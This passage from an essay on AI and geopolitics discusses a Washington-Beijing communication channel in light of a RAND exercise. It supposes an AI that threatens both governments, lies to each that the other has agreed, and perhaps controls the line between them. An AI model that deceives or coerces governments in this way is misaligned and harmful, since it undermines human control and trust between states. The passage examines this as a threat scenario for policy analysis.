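Even a basic channel between Washington and Beijing could help with the problem that dominated the RAND exercise. The two governments could tell each other that they had not launched an attack, and exchange evidence about who had. If an AI threatened both, they could compare its messages to see whether it had promised each the same thing, or falsely told each that the other had agreed. This would work only if the AI did not control the line and each government believed what its rival said.

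The channel does not commit either government to defend anyone. Two great powers with a private line could use it to organise resistance or to agree to give up a third country. That country would not take part in the discussion and might learn of the decision only when no help came.
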